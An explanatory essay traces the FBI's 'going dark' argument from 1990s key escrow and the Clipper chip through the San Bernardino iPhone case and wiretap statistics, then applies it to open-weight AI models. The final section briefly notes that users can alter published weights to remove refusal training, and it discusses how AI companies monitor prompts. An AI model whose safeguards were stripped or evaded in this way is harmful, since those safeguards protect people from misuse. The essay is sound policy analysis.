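# The FBI's "going dark" argument and its return in the debate over open-weight AI

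## The FBI's claim that encryption was blinding investigators, up to 2015

"Going dark" is the FBI's name for the gap between what the law lets investigators collect and what they can actually obtain. Even with a judge's order, they may be unable to read a message or the contents of a phone. The FBI first used the phrase about wiretaps and, from 2014, mostly about encryption. The phrase has returned in arguments about open-weight AI models, which anyone with the hardware can download and run in private, so no company sees how they are used, keeps a record of that use or can stop it.

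### Wiretaps, CALEA and who holds the key

Federal investigators tap communications under two statutes. Title III of a 1968 crime act covers criminal cases, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 covers spies and terrorists. Caproni (2011), then the FBI's general counsel, listed Title III's requirements in *Going Dark*, her testimony to a House subcommittee. The investigator must show a judge probable cause that the target is involved in a listed felony, that other methods have failed or would probably fail or be too dangerous, and that the tap will produce evidence. The order lapses after 30 days. Caproni did not object to these requirements and called the FBI's legal powers adequate.

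The government has always relied on phone companies to carry out wiretap orders. In the early 1990s, digital switching made mobile calls harder to tap. Congress responded in 1994 with the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which required telephone carriers to build their networks so that they could isolate one customer's calls and deliver them to the government. Regulators later extended this requirement to broadband providers and to internet telephony that connects with the ordinary phone network, but it still did not cover webmail, social networks or peer-to-peer services.

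CALEA also has a clause on encryption, which *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) describes as a concession that privacy advocates won. Under this clause, a carrier must decrypt a customer's messages only if it supplied the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. So extending CALEA to every app while keeping this clause would not require a company to decrypt messages if it never had the key.

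Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a secret value, can read it. Whether the police can read the data depends largely on who has that key. Many companies encrypt their customers' messages strongly but keep a key of their own, so they can still answer a warrant. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient hold the keys, so the company carrying the messages cannot read them. This obstructs wiretaps, which collect what the FBI calls "data in motion". Device encryption protects what is stored on a phone or computer until the owner's passcode unlocks it, which obstructs searches of seized phones for what the FBI calls "data at rest".

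### The Clipper chip

The argument over whether governments may limit encryption this strong, or demand a way into it, dates to the "crypto wars" of the 1990s. *End-to-End Encryption and “Going Dark”* (Schneier, 2026) reprints the abstract of a law article that describes three rounds of the dispute: the 1990s, roughly 2010 to 2015, and the current one over end-to-end encryption.

The first round began in 1992, when AT&T announced a device that plugged in between the base and handset of an ordinary phone and encrypted calls well enough that no wiretap of the day could have recovered them. Blaze, who worked at AT&T's Bell Laboratories at the time, recounts in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the government persuaded AT&T to replace the device's cipher with a new one from the National Security Agency (NSA), which included a way for wiretappers to decrypt calls, and agreed to buy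 a quantity of the devices at over $1,000 each. The White House announced the new design, the Clipper chip, in April 1993.

Clipper used key escrow, meaning that someone other than the user keeps a copy of the key for release to the authorities. Every chip had its own permanent key. The government split its copy of that key between two agencies, one in the Commerce Department and one in the Treasury, so that neither could decrypt anything alone. For each call, the two phones set up a new shared key, and the chip sent a copy of it, encrypted with the permanent key and labelled with the chip's serial number. Agents with a court order would record the call and this data, use the serial number to get both halves of the permanent key from the agencies, and combine them to decrypt the call's key and then the call itself. An eavesdropper without the escrowed halves would have had to break the NSA's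 full-strength cipher.

The Clipper chip had little support outside the government. Kehl and colleagues count two favourable responses among the 320 comments a federal standards agency received on the proposal. A poll in March 1994 found that 80 percent of Americans opposed it. Senator Patrick Leahy asked why a sophisticated criminal would choose encryption whose keys the government held. In 1994 Blaze discovered that a user could defeat the escrow and still use the chip's strong cipher.

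Accounts differ on why the scheme failed. Kehl and colleagues call Blaze's finding the final blow. Blaze thinks escrow would have failed anyway, because a growing database of everyone's keys was an attractive target for theft and because Clipper required special hardware just as software encryption was becoming nearly free. *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a scholarly article, treats industry's warning that escrow would hold back American technology companies in world markets as the deciding factor. These explanations are compatible. The flaw Blaze found and the special hardware were specific to Clipper, but the danger of stolen keys and the worry about foreign customers apply to later escrow schemes too. The government tried several of those, using export licences for strong encryption as leverage, before it gave up and lifted nearly all limits on retail exports in September 1999.

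In 1992, the FBI's Advanced Telephony Unit warned that within three years no more than 40 percent of Title III wiretaps would be intelligible, and that at worst none would be. A group of cryptographers recalled the warning in a 2015 report, reprinted in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Counterterrorism, Counterintelligence, and the Challenges of “Going Dark”* (2018).

### A narrower complaint in 2011

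The FBI had a "Going Dark" program by about 2009. In February 2011 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, received papers on it in response to a two-year-old records request, according to beSpacific's *FOIA Request Yields FBI Documents on Expanding Federal Surveillance Laws*. Caproni testified that same month and described a much narrower problem than the one that became famous.

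Caproni defined going dark as a gap between authority and capability. She said she was talking about live interception, not stored data, and that the remedy did not require fundamental changes in encryption technology. She granted that very sophisticated criminals would always find channels that are almost impossible to tap, and that the government would have to develop individual methods for those cases. She was concerned about ordinary internet companies that had never built a tap and might need months, sometimes years, to build one after receiving an order.

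Caproni described two cases. In one, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) broke up the cocaine side of a smuggling organisation but could not prosecute the arms-trafficking side, whose leader deliberately used services without intercept capability. In the other, the FBI convicted a man who had found underage girls through a social network and sold them for sex. The agents never applied for a wiretap because the network could not carry one out, and Caproni said this led to a weaker case and a lighter sentence.

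By Caproni's account, both providers failed because they lacked the equipment, not because of encryption. That fits the official figures. Blaze noted in 2011 that, in the latest federal wiretap report, investigators had encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps, and it had not kept them from the evidence in any of the six. But the count covers only wiretaps that someone applied for, and in Caproni's second case agents did not bother to apply.

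Robert Mueller, then FBI director, failed to persuade Congress to extend the interception duty. In June 2013 the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden revealed the agency's mass surveillance programs, and American technology companies began to encrypt more to win back their customers' trust. In September 2014 Apple announced that phones running its new operating system would encrypt their contents by default. Google announced the same for Android within days. Neither company would be able to unlock the phones for the police.

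### Comey's argument

James Comey, Mueller's successor, replied on 16 October 2014 in a speech at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. As Comey (2014), in *Going Dark*, put it, the law had not kept up with technology. His case comes down to this:

1. Investigators already have the legal authority, under a judge's order, to intercept communications and to search devices.
2. Their technical ability to use that authority is falling. For data in motion, suspects hop between networks and apps, and most of the thousands of companies that carry messages have no duty under CALEA to be ready for a tap. For data at rest, default encryption shuts out even the maker of the phone.
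3. Sophisticated criminals will come to rely on the tools that keep investigators out.
4. Therefore companies should build the means of answering court orders into their products, and Congress should update the law so that every communications service meets the same standard.

The conclusion also requires that investigators cannot get what they need some other way, and that companies can build in access without doing more harm than the access prevents. Comey did not list these as premises, but he spent a good part of the speech defending them.

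Most of FBI Director James Comey's advance replies concerned other ways investigators might get the evidence. He agreed that they would still have metadata, such as call records and location, but said that it does not include content and can be hard to get when time is short. Apple had pointed out that much of a phone's data is also stored in cloud backups, which the company can hand over. Comey answered that backups do not hold everything, and that the people with the most to hide are the most likely to turn them off. He also said the FBI could not simply guess the passcode, because even a supercomputer would struggle with modern encryption and some devices erase the key after too many wrong tries. He doubted that the law allowed the government to force owners to reveal their passcodes, and argued that a man facing 30 years for producing child pornography would choose 30 days in jail for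 contempt of court instead.

He had less to offer on the second step. He rejected the term "back door" and said the FBI wanted a "front door", an open route defined by statute that engineers would build in from the start rather than add later. In Johnson's *Privacy Advocates Don't Buy FBI's Warning About Encryption Practices*, a radio report that week, Christopher Soghoian of the American Civil Liberties Union said that with end-to-end encryption, the only logical way to give the police access is to escrow a key, and that people will try to steal the keys wherever they are. Such a system would, in effect, be Clipper again. The "front door" proposal dealt with who could legally get access and on whose authority, but it did not answer Soghoian's engineering objection that the keys could be stolen.

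The third premise also weakens the argument. If sophisticated criminals choose their tools carefully, they can abandon a product once Congress requires it to give investigators access, and switch to a foreign or home-made one. Leahy had made this point about Clipper, and Caproni had largely conceded it. The argument is stronger for careless criminals, who keep their phones' default settings. Before 2014, those settings left their data accessible to investigators with a warrant, but the new defaults would not. Comey relied more on this version in 2015, when he told senators that the change in the previous two years was encryption's move from being available to being the default.

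### What his cases show

Comey cited cases in the speech to support his argument. In Louisiana, data on two phones showed how a sex offender had posed as a girl to lure a 12-year-old boy, whom he then murdered. In Los Angeles, text messages proved that a mother had caused her two-year-old daughter's death and that the father knew what was going on. DEA agents in Kansas City used texts to trace heroin behind 12 overdoses, five of them fatal. In Sacramento, GPS data placed a hit-and-run driver at the scene. In Kansas, data from a phone, including a deleted video, cleared several teenagers accused of rape.

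Then he said, "These are cases in which we had access to the evidence we needed." The cases therefore show that phones often hold valuable evidence, which few people disputed, but not how often investigators lose that evidence or how many prosecutions collapse as a result. Nor do they all show that the phone was indispensable. Traffic cameras had led the police to the Sacramento driver before anyone looked at his phone, and the Los Angeles parents had texted relatives, whose own phones presumably had copies of the messages.

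Comey gave no figure for actual losses. He said only that the FBI was seeing "more and more" locked devices that it believed held significant evidence. When questioned after the speech, he could not name a case in which access to a phone had saved someone the police would not otherwise have rescued, according to the Associated Press report *FBI: cellphone encryption would impede criminal investigations* (Tucker and Gillum, 2014). "Logic tells me there are going to be cases like that," he said. He may well have been right, but this was a prediction, and his speech had asked Congress to legislate on it.

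### Congress and the White House in 2015

Comey made the case to two Senate committees on 8 July 2015, this time with a more urgent example. In the transcript of the morning session, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Going Dark* (2015), he describes how the Islamic State group reached about 21,000 English-language followers on Twitter, picked out those who seemed willing to kill and moved them to an end-to-end encrypted app. The FBI could follow them on Twitter but not in the app, where messages intercepted under a court order would be "gobbledygook". This example supported his argument much better than the Brookings cases because it described a loss as it was happening. Even so, Comey said that the FBI was so far stopping the plots with informants and undercover agents, and he declined a senator's invitation to say that Americans would certainly die.

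Sally Yates, the deputy attorney general, testified beside Comey and asked for less than he had at Brookings. She said the department wanted each company to keep some ability of its own to answer court orders, without giving the government a door of any kind or any keys. The department was not proposing legislation for now. She presented this as a departure from 1990s proposals, under which the government would have held the keys. It was a departure in that respect, but it changes little for end-to-end encryption. A company that can read its users' messages on request is not offering end-to-end encryption, and it has to guard its copy of the keys just as the government would have.

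Senator Al Franken asked how often encryption was thwarting investigations. Yates replied that it was "really hard to prove a negative". Agents do not prepare a laborious wiretap application when they know they will get only scrambled text, so the statistics omit these cases. Her answer is fair for wiretaps but poor for phones, because an agency can count the phones it has seized under a warrant and cannot open.

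In their written statement, *Going Dark*, Yates and Comey (2015) added one more criminal case. A long-haul trucker had kidnapped and repeatedly assaulted his girlfriend, then claimed that she had consented, and a video on his phone proved otherwise. This is the best of the examples because the dispute was about consent, which other kinds of record could hardly have settled. But as in the other cases, the police had opened the phone.

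The FBI was losing the argument inside the administration. Roll Call's *Administration Working Group Shies Away From Proposing Encryption “Backdoors”* (2015) reported that a working group had found four "technically feasible" ways of giving the police access, all with drawbacks. A leaked White House paper set out three options, none of which involved seeking a law. Benjamin Wittes wrote in Lawfare that September that if those were the choices, industry had already won. The administration decided against seeking legislation at a Cabinet meeting on 1 October, according to AppleInsider's *Obama administration opts to avoid mandatory decryption for law enforcement requests*. A week later, in *Threats to the Homeland*, Comey (2015) told a third Senate committee that the administration "is not seeking legislation at this time".

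The Obama administration decided not to seek a way into encrypted user data because officials concluded that any opening for American agencies would also be one for China, Russia, cybercriminals and terrorists, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Obama won’t seek door to encrypted user data* (2015) reported. This was the point on which Comey had defended his position least well. The officials' conclusion did not require them to reject the FBI's claim that it was losing evidence. Lin (2015), a cybersecurity scholar at Stanford, pointed out in *The Administration Decision on Encryption Policy* that the decision would bind nobody after January 2017. He thought that a single horrific attack planned over encrypted channels could lead to its reversal, and offered to bet anyone a cup of coffee that the argument would return before the next president took office.

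## How the claim was answered and tested, from 2015 on

Critics gave the FBI two answers that are easily confused. The first was that nobody knew how to build a way in for the police that thieves and foreign spies could not also use. The second was that investigators were not short of evidence, because they had more sources than ever. Either answer could be right without the other, because whether a safe way in can be built is a separate question from whether the police need the evidence it would provide.

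### The security objection

Fifteen computer scientists and security specialists, many of whom had studied key escrow together in 1997, made the security case against giving police access to encrypted messages in *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). The paper started with the most natural way to provide that access in a messaging app. An app can encrypt a message with one key and then encrypt that key so that only the recipient can recover it. To let investigators read the message, the app would also encrypt that key for an escrow agent who holds a master key. An officer with a court order would take the intercepted message to the agent, who would unlock it.

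The first problem with a master key is that it has to last. Companies were moving to forward secrecy, in which two devices agree on a new key for each session and then delete it. A thief who breaks into such a system can read messages only from the break-in until someone notices it, whereas one who steals a master key can read everything ever sent under it, including messages recorded years before. Abelson and colleagues concluded that every known method of escrow is incompatible with forward secrecy. Many newer systems also use the temporary key to prove that nobody has forged or altered the message, so an outsider who obtained that key could not only read messages but also write them in the sender's name.

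Building in access also makes software more complicated, and each new feature can interact with the others in ways its designers did not foresee. CALEA, the 1994 wiretap law, applied to carriers that used similar equipment, but a general rule would reach hundreds of thousands of developers around the world. Their access features would usually operate in secret, which would make them hard to test. Carriers were the easier case, yet when the NSA examined telephone switches built to meet wiretapping mandates, it found security problems in every one submitted for testing.

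Someone would then have to guard the keys. Engineers normally protect a very valuable key by keeping it offline or splitting it among several holders, as the government did with Clipper. Investigators wanted rapid access, which made both precautions impractical. Abelson and colleagues cited earlier breaches of systems built for lawful surveillance. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, unknown parties used the wiretapping interface in a Vodafone switch to listen to 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister. Chinese agents had also broken into Google's database of surveillance targets.

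"Keys Under Doormats" suggested that the greatest obstacle to government access might be legal. If the US government can demand access, so can the British and Chinese governments, and a British developer with users in China would have to decide whether to open their messages to the Chinese police. French and German organisations would have little reason to buy a product that the US government could read. Installing a key for each country before sale would not cover phones that travellers bring in, which are the phones most likely to matter in a terrorism case.

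None of this proves that safe access is impossible. Abelson and colleagues had no design to analyse, because Comey had offered little beyond the phrase "front door", and they asked governments to publish concrete requirements. The Greek and Google intrusions are also evidence by analogy, since neither involved escrowed keys. The argument does show that the requirements conflict. Access that is fast and covert, works on old messages and serves thousands of agencies needs a long-lived secret that many people can use, and such a secret is very hard to keep. A proposal that gave up speed, for instance, would face a weaker objection.

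The objection is also weaker for phones than for messages, because forward secrecy does not apply and a thief needs the phone as well as the key. Cyrus Vance, the Manhattan district attorney, based his case on this. In *Written Testimony of New York County District Attorney Cyrus R. Vance, Jr*, Vance (2016) asked the House Judiciary Committee to make Apple and Google keep the ability to open a seized phone under a warrant, without giving the government a key. Apple had done this until September 2014. The committee then asked Apple in writing whether anyone had ever compromised its old method. In a second *Written Testimony of New York County District Attorney Cyrus R. Vance, Jr*, given to a Senate committee that July, Vance (2016) quoted the company's reply that the process "was not, to our knowledge, compromised."

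That is probably the best evidence anyone produced against the security objection, because it is a track record rather than a forecast. But it covers only one company running its own process. Under a general mandate, phone makers would have to check the credentials of thousands of police agencies worldwide and confirm that each request concerned a phone the agency lawfully held. Abelson and colleagues added that this would be partly avoided if police shipped phones to the manufacturer, but the manufacturer would still have to store, for years, keys that open all its customers' devices.

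### The argument that investigators are not blind

On 1 February 2016 a group convened by Harvard's Berkman Center for Internet & Society published the best-known version of the other answer. Gasser, Gertner and colleagues (2016), in *Don’t Panic*, left the security question to others and asked whether "going dark" was an accurate description. The twelve signatories were a mixed group. They included Matthew Olsen, a former director of the National Counterterrorism Center; Jack Goldsmith, an assistant attorney general under George W. Bush; Nancy Gertner, a retired federal judge; and Susan Landau and Bruce Schneier, who had also co-written *Keys under doormats*. Two members who still worked for the government could not sign. The group had five findings:

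1. Companies are unlikely to adopt end-to-end encryption everywhere. Most of them depend on user data for advertising revenue and for features such as search and password recovery.
2. Software is too fragmented for encryption to become comprehensive without much more coordination. Only about 32 percent of Android devices were running a version released in November 2014, for example, and end-to-end encryption works only when both people's apps support it.
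3. Networked sensors in televisions, cars, toys and household appliances will give investigators new ways to watch and listen.
4. Metadata is unencrypted and will mostly stay so, because phone and email systems need it to operate.
5. These trends raise new questions about privacy, and the encryption debate was largely ignoring them.

Gasser and colleagues described a patchy landscape instead of a closing aperture. It would always have "pockets of dimness and some dark spots", but other areas were getting brighter. The last finding is therefore more a warning to the public than a reply to the FBI. Jonathan Zittrain, one of the group's conveners, wrote in an appended statement that what should reassure officials "is what should also trouble everyone".

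The image describes surveillance as a whole rather well, but it is less useful to a detective with one case, who needs a particular conversation and cannot replace it with more data of another kind. The group did not suggest that other data necessarily solved the FBI's problem, and Zittrain conceded that the big picture was "small solace to a prosecutor holding both a warrant and an iPhone". The group also repeated one of Comey's later examples. Before an attack in Garland, Texas, one of the terrorists exchanged 109 messages with a terrorist overseas, and the FBI could not read any of them. The message count is metadata, from which the FBI could learn a good deal about who was in contact with whom, but nothing about what they planned. This was an actual loss for the FBI, unlike the cases in Comey's 2014 speech.

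Some readers thought the group had dismissed the problem. The Intercept's *Is Law Enforcement Going Dark Because of Encryption* (2016) said the group had concluded that the experts "don't really need to worry about it". Olsen, who had signed the group's five findings, disagreed. In an interview with The Cipher Brief, *Making Progress on the “Going Dark” Debate*, he called going dark "a real problem" and said there was no debate that agencies had lost access to communications. He wanted the FBI to keep pressing its argument while looking for other channels.

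Vance sent the group a letter in reply on 5 February, and the Berkman Center posted it on the report's web page. In March he testified to the House about why he thought other sources were not enough. He made much the same points about metadata and cloud backups as Comey had in 2014, and added that prosecutors need the words of a conversation to prove intent. Apple's iMessages travel over Apple's servers, so phone carriers have neither their content nor their metadata, and no regulation required Apple to keep that information. This last point weakens the Berkman findings most. Metadata may well stay unencrypted, but it helps the police only if a company they can reach has kept it.

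### The San Bernardino iPhone

A major test case for the dispute came within weeks. On 2 December 2015 Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and died in a shootout with the police. The FBI seized Farook's work iPhone the next day. Agents feared the phone would destroy its data after ten wrong guesses, so they could not try every passcode. On 16 February 2016 prosecutors obtained an order requiring Apple to help, and the FBI asked the company to write software that would disable this protection. Apple refused. Its chief executive, Tim Cook, called the software "something we consider too dangerous to create" and argued that in the wrong hands it could unlock any iPhone a person physically held.

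The request differed from key escrow in that Apple did not have the passcode. Apple would have lowered the phone's defences so that the FBI could guess it. Comey told Congress on 9 February that the FBI could not get into the phone. On 1 March he repeated this and said the FBI needed Apple's help. On 21 March, before the judge had ruled, the government told the court that an outside party had demonstrated a possible method. A week later it had the data and no longer needed Apple's help.

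According to the Los Angeles Times' *Race to unlock San Bernardino shooter’s iPhone was delayed* (2018), the method cost the FBI more than $1 million and stopped working as soon as Apple updated its phones. Farook's iPhone held only information about work and nothing about the plot. The agents could not have known that beforehand, so what the phone held is weak evidence of whether they were right to want it opened.

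Amy Hess, the FBI executive in charge of its technology division, later worried that colleagues had kept quiet about what they could do and so had led her and Comey to mislead Congress. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018) cleared them on that point, finding no evidence that the FBI could open the phone when Comey testified. But it also found that the FBI had not asked everyone who might be able to help. The head of its Remote Operations Unit, which breaks into computers, began contacting outside vendors only after a managers' meeting on 11 February, five days before the court order. He already knew that one vendor was almost 90 percent of the way to a solution. He asked it to hurry, and it came forward on 16 March.

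The head of the hacking unit blamed what he understood to be a ban on using classified national-security tools in criminal cases. The head of the forensic unit leading the work recalled only a preference against it, but he had never checked that the hacking unit had been consulted. His colleague said the forensic unit's head was "definitely not happy" that the case against Apple could not go on. The Los Angeles Times reported that Hess told the inspector general the FBI had seen the phone as "the poster child case".

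The FBI had told a court and Congress that it needed Apple's help, but it got into the phone without Apple nearly six weeks after the order. Its statement was honest, but it depended on which engineers someone had thought to ask. Any claim that investigators "lack the technical means" has this weakness, since the means depend partly on money and effort. In her statement for *Don't Panic*, Landau had recommended getting in this way, by exploiting flaws that already exist in phones and apps. This costs more per investigation but leaves everyone else's communications far more secure.

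Vance replied that a million dollars was more than the budgets of all the law enforcement agencies in many counties, and that many local agencies have no forensic laboratory. He is right that hacking does not restore what investigators had before 2014, when Apple could open a phone under an ordinary warrant. Police can use hacking only in cases that justify the price, which usually include terrorism investigations but may not include an assault in a small county. Even so, two House committees jointly urged against weakening encryption in December 2016, according to Nextgov's *New York DA to Trump* (2017). They suggested training police to use metadata and helping them hack into devices instead.

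### The FBI's count of locked phones

As Deputy Attorney General Sally Yates had told the Senate, wiretaps that nobody applies for are hard to count. Locked phones are easier to count. Comey's successor, Christopher Wray, said that in 2017 the FBI had been unable to open 7,775 devices seized in investigations, and in January 2018 he called the problem "an urgent public safety issue".

The FBI's published count was roughly four to eight times too high. The Washington Post reported in May 2018 that the real total was between 1,000 and 2,000, according to *The FBI Said Phone Encryption Was Stymying It in Almost 8,000 Cases* (Meyer, 2018). One internal estimate put it at 1,200, according to 9to5Mac's *FBI ‘repeatedly’ overstated the number of devices it couldn’t access*. The FBI had discovered the mistake a month before the Post's story, after citing the figure for about half a year, and blamed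 "programming errors". *FBI 'Grossly Inflated' Statistics on Investigations Stymied by Encrypted Smartphones* (MacRumors, 2018) explained that the FBI had drawn on three separate databases and counted the same phones repeatedly.

A thousand locked phones is still a large number, and the correction did not affect the local figures. Those were better evidence because Vance also reported how many devices his laboratory had received. Between autumn 2014 and March 2016, it received about 670 Apple devices and could not open 175 of them, or 26 percent. In the last few months of that period, it failed to open about half. By July the number of locked devices had passed 310, and a partial list from other local agencies brought the total to more than a thousand.

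Neither count shows how many cases failed. A locked phone may belong to someone whom prosecutors convict on other evidence. Vance did describe one case in which a locked phone limited the charges. His office believed a man was running a human trafficking operation but, without the contents of his phone, could charge him only with promoting prostitution. Vance also quoted a defendant in a sex crimes case who, on a recorded jail telephone, was delighted that the police could no longer open his phone and called it perhaps "[a]nother gift from God". The recording supports both Vance's claim that criminals had noticed the new encryption and the Berkman group's claim that people leave evidence elsewhere.

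### Encrypted wiretaps, 2015 to 2025

The longest official data series on the subject is the annual Wiretap Report, which covers taps that federal and state judges authorise in criminal cases. Its 2015 figures gave almost no support to Comey's warnings to Congress that year. The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* (2016) noted that state investigators encountered encryption in seven taps, down from 22 the year before, and that federal investigators encountered it in six, two of which they decrypted.

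The figures look very different ten years later. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*, published in June 2026, lists 1,735 authorised taps. Investigators reported encryption in 229 state taps and 296 federal ones, and 229 + 296 = 525, which is 30.3 percent of 1,735. They failed to decipher 217 of the state taps and 269 of the federal ones, 486 in all, or 28.0 percent of the total. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2024* supplies the middle row of this comparison:

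| Year | Authorised wiretaps | Taps with encryption | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 4,148 | 13 | 0.3% |
| 2024 | 2,297 | 608 | 26.5% |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 525 | 30.3% |

Comey was right about the direction of the trend well before the official figures showed it. The share of wiretaps that encountered encryption rose partly because the total number of wiretaps fell, but the number of encrypted wiretaps also grew about fortyfold. When investigators encounter encryption, they now fail to break it more than 90% of the time.

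The series has large gaps. It leaves out foreign-intelligence taps, as the U.S. Courts' *2025 Wiretap Report* (2026) notes, so it misses many of the terrorism cases that Comey stressed. It also does not cover seized phones. Prosecutors sent the courts no data for 329 of the 2025 taps. If the encryption counts come only from prosecutors' reports, the share among the remaining 1,406 taps is about 37 percent. Prosecutors also fill in the forms differently. According to a 2021 Federal Judicial Center study quoted by the law firm Zuckerman Spaeder, every county prosecutor may have "a unique interpretation of what must be reported".

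The figures also leave out the wiretaps that agents never request. If Yates was right, applications should fall as encryption spreads, and they did fall, by 58 percent in ten years. But officials gave other reasons for the latest drop. The Drug Enforcement Administration had cleared a backlog of old cases the year before, and Homeland Security investigators cited government shutdowns, changed priorities and staff losses. The decline is consistent with Yates's argument but is weak evidence for it.

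An encrypted tap may still be useful to investigators. The report does not show how much of each tap they could read, and about half of the taps installed in 2025 were on voice calls. By the end of the year, the 2025 taps had led to 5,633 arrests, slightly more than the year before, though convictions fell by 30 percent.

These numbers count against part of the Berkman forecast. In 2016 Gasser and colleagues wrote that few of the encryption announcements of 2014 had yet put data beyond the government's reach, and that it was not clear the wave would continue. It did continue, at least in wiretaps. They also expected advertising to discourage companies from adopting end-to-end encryption, although Facebook's WhatsApp had already announced it in November 2014. Their literal prediction, that such encryption would not become ubiquitous, still holds, since about 70 percent of wiretaps in 2025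 had no reported encryption. But an encrypted service can cause the FBI trouble without being ubiquitous, as long as suspects use it.

The prediction about metadata was safer, since a network cannot deliver a message without a destination address. It is harder to tell whether metadata, cloud backups and household sensors have made up for the unreadable messages. The Wiretap Report does not count evidence from those sources, and neither Comey nor his critics offered a measure of how often one kind of evidence had replaced another.

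## The same claim made about open-weight AI models, from 2022 on

Until September 2014, Apple could open a seized iPhone when the police brought a warrant. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers is now in a similar position, because it stores its users' conversations in a form it can read. When someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home, no such company is involved. The FBI's old complaint partly fits this situation, and police agencies and child-protection groups have made versions of it since 2023.

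### What a hosted model gives investigators

People use a hosted model through an account. The company typically has an email address for the account, payment details if the user subscribes, the network addresses the user connected from, and the stored prompts and answers. It can also intervene when someone misuses the model. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), when people try to find child sexual abuse material through ChatGPT, OpenAI shows them a warning, removes the conversation and suspends their access for 24 hours. If they keep trying, it may close the account or report them to the authorities.

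In October 2025 Forbes reported the first known US federal warrant to OpenAI for user data. Riana Pfefferkorn describes the case in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, an analysis for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Homeland Security Investigations wanted to identify the administrator of several dark-web sites that carried child abuse material. The administrator told an undercover agent how he used ChatGPT, giving specific prompts and some of the answers. The agent quoted this text in the warrant application. The warrant ordered OpenAI to find the account it came from and hand over names, addresses, payment data and the user's other conversations. OpenAI apparently complied by sending a spreadsheet. The government has since arrested a suspect, but the spreadsheet's contents are not public, so it is unclear how much they contributed to the arrest.

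The lead came from the suspect himself, and OpenAI connected a piece of text with an account. If he had run an open-weight model on his own computer, the agent would have had the same text but no company to take it to.

The law on such requests is fairly clear, though it predates chatbots by decades. The Stored Communications Act governs when a provider must give the police its customers' messages. Pfefferkorn's *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* argues that the Act covers prompts even though no person receives them, because courts have treated traffic between a person and a website as electronic communication for over 20 years and have counted search queries as "contents". On this reasoning, prompts and the model's answers are also contents, and the police need a warrant for both. The OpenAI application cited the Act, which suggests that the government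 agrees, although Pfefferkorn acknowledged that the agent may have copied the wording from his usual template. The FBI has also used a warrant to obtain a known suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot.

With hosted models, investigators have both the legal authority and the technical means, the combination Comey said they were losing. They had not used it much by the end of 2024. OpenAI received 71 government requests for user data in the second half of that year, about twice as many as in the first half. Pfefferkorn expected the number to keep rising, on the principle "if you keep it, they will come".

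The OpenAI warrant also worked backwards from a prompt to an unknown person. Pfefferkorn thought it acceptable because it sought a single account that had produced distinctive text, but a later warrant might ask for everyone who had typed a common question. The Electronic Frontier Foundation wants AI companies to fight such bulk orders in court and to hold less data that the police could demand. Google has done something similar with location records. Pfefferkorn noted that warrants for everyone who had been near a given place grew to over a quarter of all the US warrants Google received. Google then changed how it stored the data so that it could no longer comply. An AI company could do the same with prompts, because it decides whether to keep a record of what people type into the models it hosts.

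### Four claims about a model on a private computer

An open-weight model is a set of files. Once someone has downloaded them, the prompts and answers can stay on that person's computer, which does not need an internet connection. The user has no account with a model company and makes no payment for use. Investigators have nothing that corresponds to OpenAI's spreadsheet unless they get hold of the computer.

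People who worry about this usually make several claims at once:

1. The model need not refuse. Users can alter the published weights to weaken or remove the training that makes a model turn down harmful requests.
2. Nobody watches the use. No company screens the prompts, so nobody warns the user or alerts the police.
3. No third party holds a record. Investigators who later learn of the use have no company on which to serve a warrant.
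4. Nobody can recall the model. A company can correct or switch off a hosted model, but it cannot take back copies that other people have downloaded.

The missing record is the closest match to "going dark", because a judge would sign the order and no company would have the data. The missing watcher is a looser match. Comey asked for the messages of particular suspects under a court order. He did not ask phone companies to listen to every call and report the suspicious ones, which is roughly how AI companies screen their users' conversations. When a user moves to a model on a private computer, the police lose tips of a kind they never got from the telephone network, although email and photo services have long supplied such tips by scanning for known abuse images.

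The claims about refusal and recall concern prevention. They have no real counterpart in the encryption debate, because an encrypted phone can hide a plan but does not help anyone write it. A hosted model that answered every request and logged everything would satisfy a detective investigating a past crime, but it would alarm anyone worried about help with weapons. If the model instead reliably refused dangerous requests and kept no logs, it would ease the worry about weapons but leave the detective without logs to search.

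The "going dark" argument also assumes that investigators have the legal authority to collect the evidence, which is sometimes uncertain for private AI use. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British organisation that finds child abuse imagery online and works to remove it. Its *Harm without limits* (2026) cites a US district court ruling that the Constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-generated child abuse imagery, though not its production. Britain, by contrast, has made it a crime to adapt or distribute models designed to produce this material. That law targets the altered model, so it addresses the claims about refusal and recall.

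### Who has made these claims

FBI officials discussed AI and crime with reporters on a press call in July 2023. Pires, in *FBI: AI Makes it Easier for Hackers to Generate Attacks*, described open-source models as the focus of police concern and quoted a senior official who expected AI-assisted crime to grow with the "adoption and democratization of AI models". The FBI did not identify which open models criminals were using. In CyberScoop's account of the same call, *FBI warns of broad AI threats facing tech companies and the public*, officials talked about fraud, extortion and fake identities without distinguishing between downloaded and hosted models. The officials were worried about what AI lets criminals do, and neither account quotes anyone saying "going dark" or complaining that the FBI had lost access to evidence.

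The FBI's emphasis was much the same three years later. FedScoop's *FBI sees Anthropic's Mythos as a law enforcement challenge* quotes Todd Hemmen, a deputy assistant director, as saying that the model's ability to find software flaws "presents future challenges for law enforcement". Mythos is a hosted model, available only to a group that the US government has approved. So although the FBI coined "going dark", these statements are about what AI can do and don't mention the missing records.

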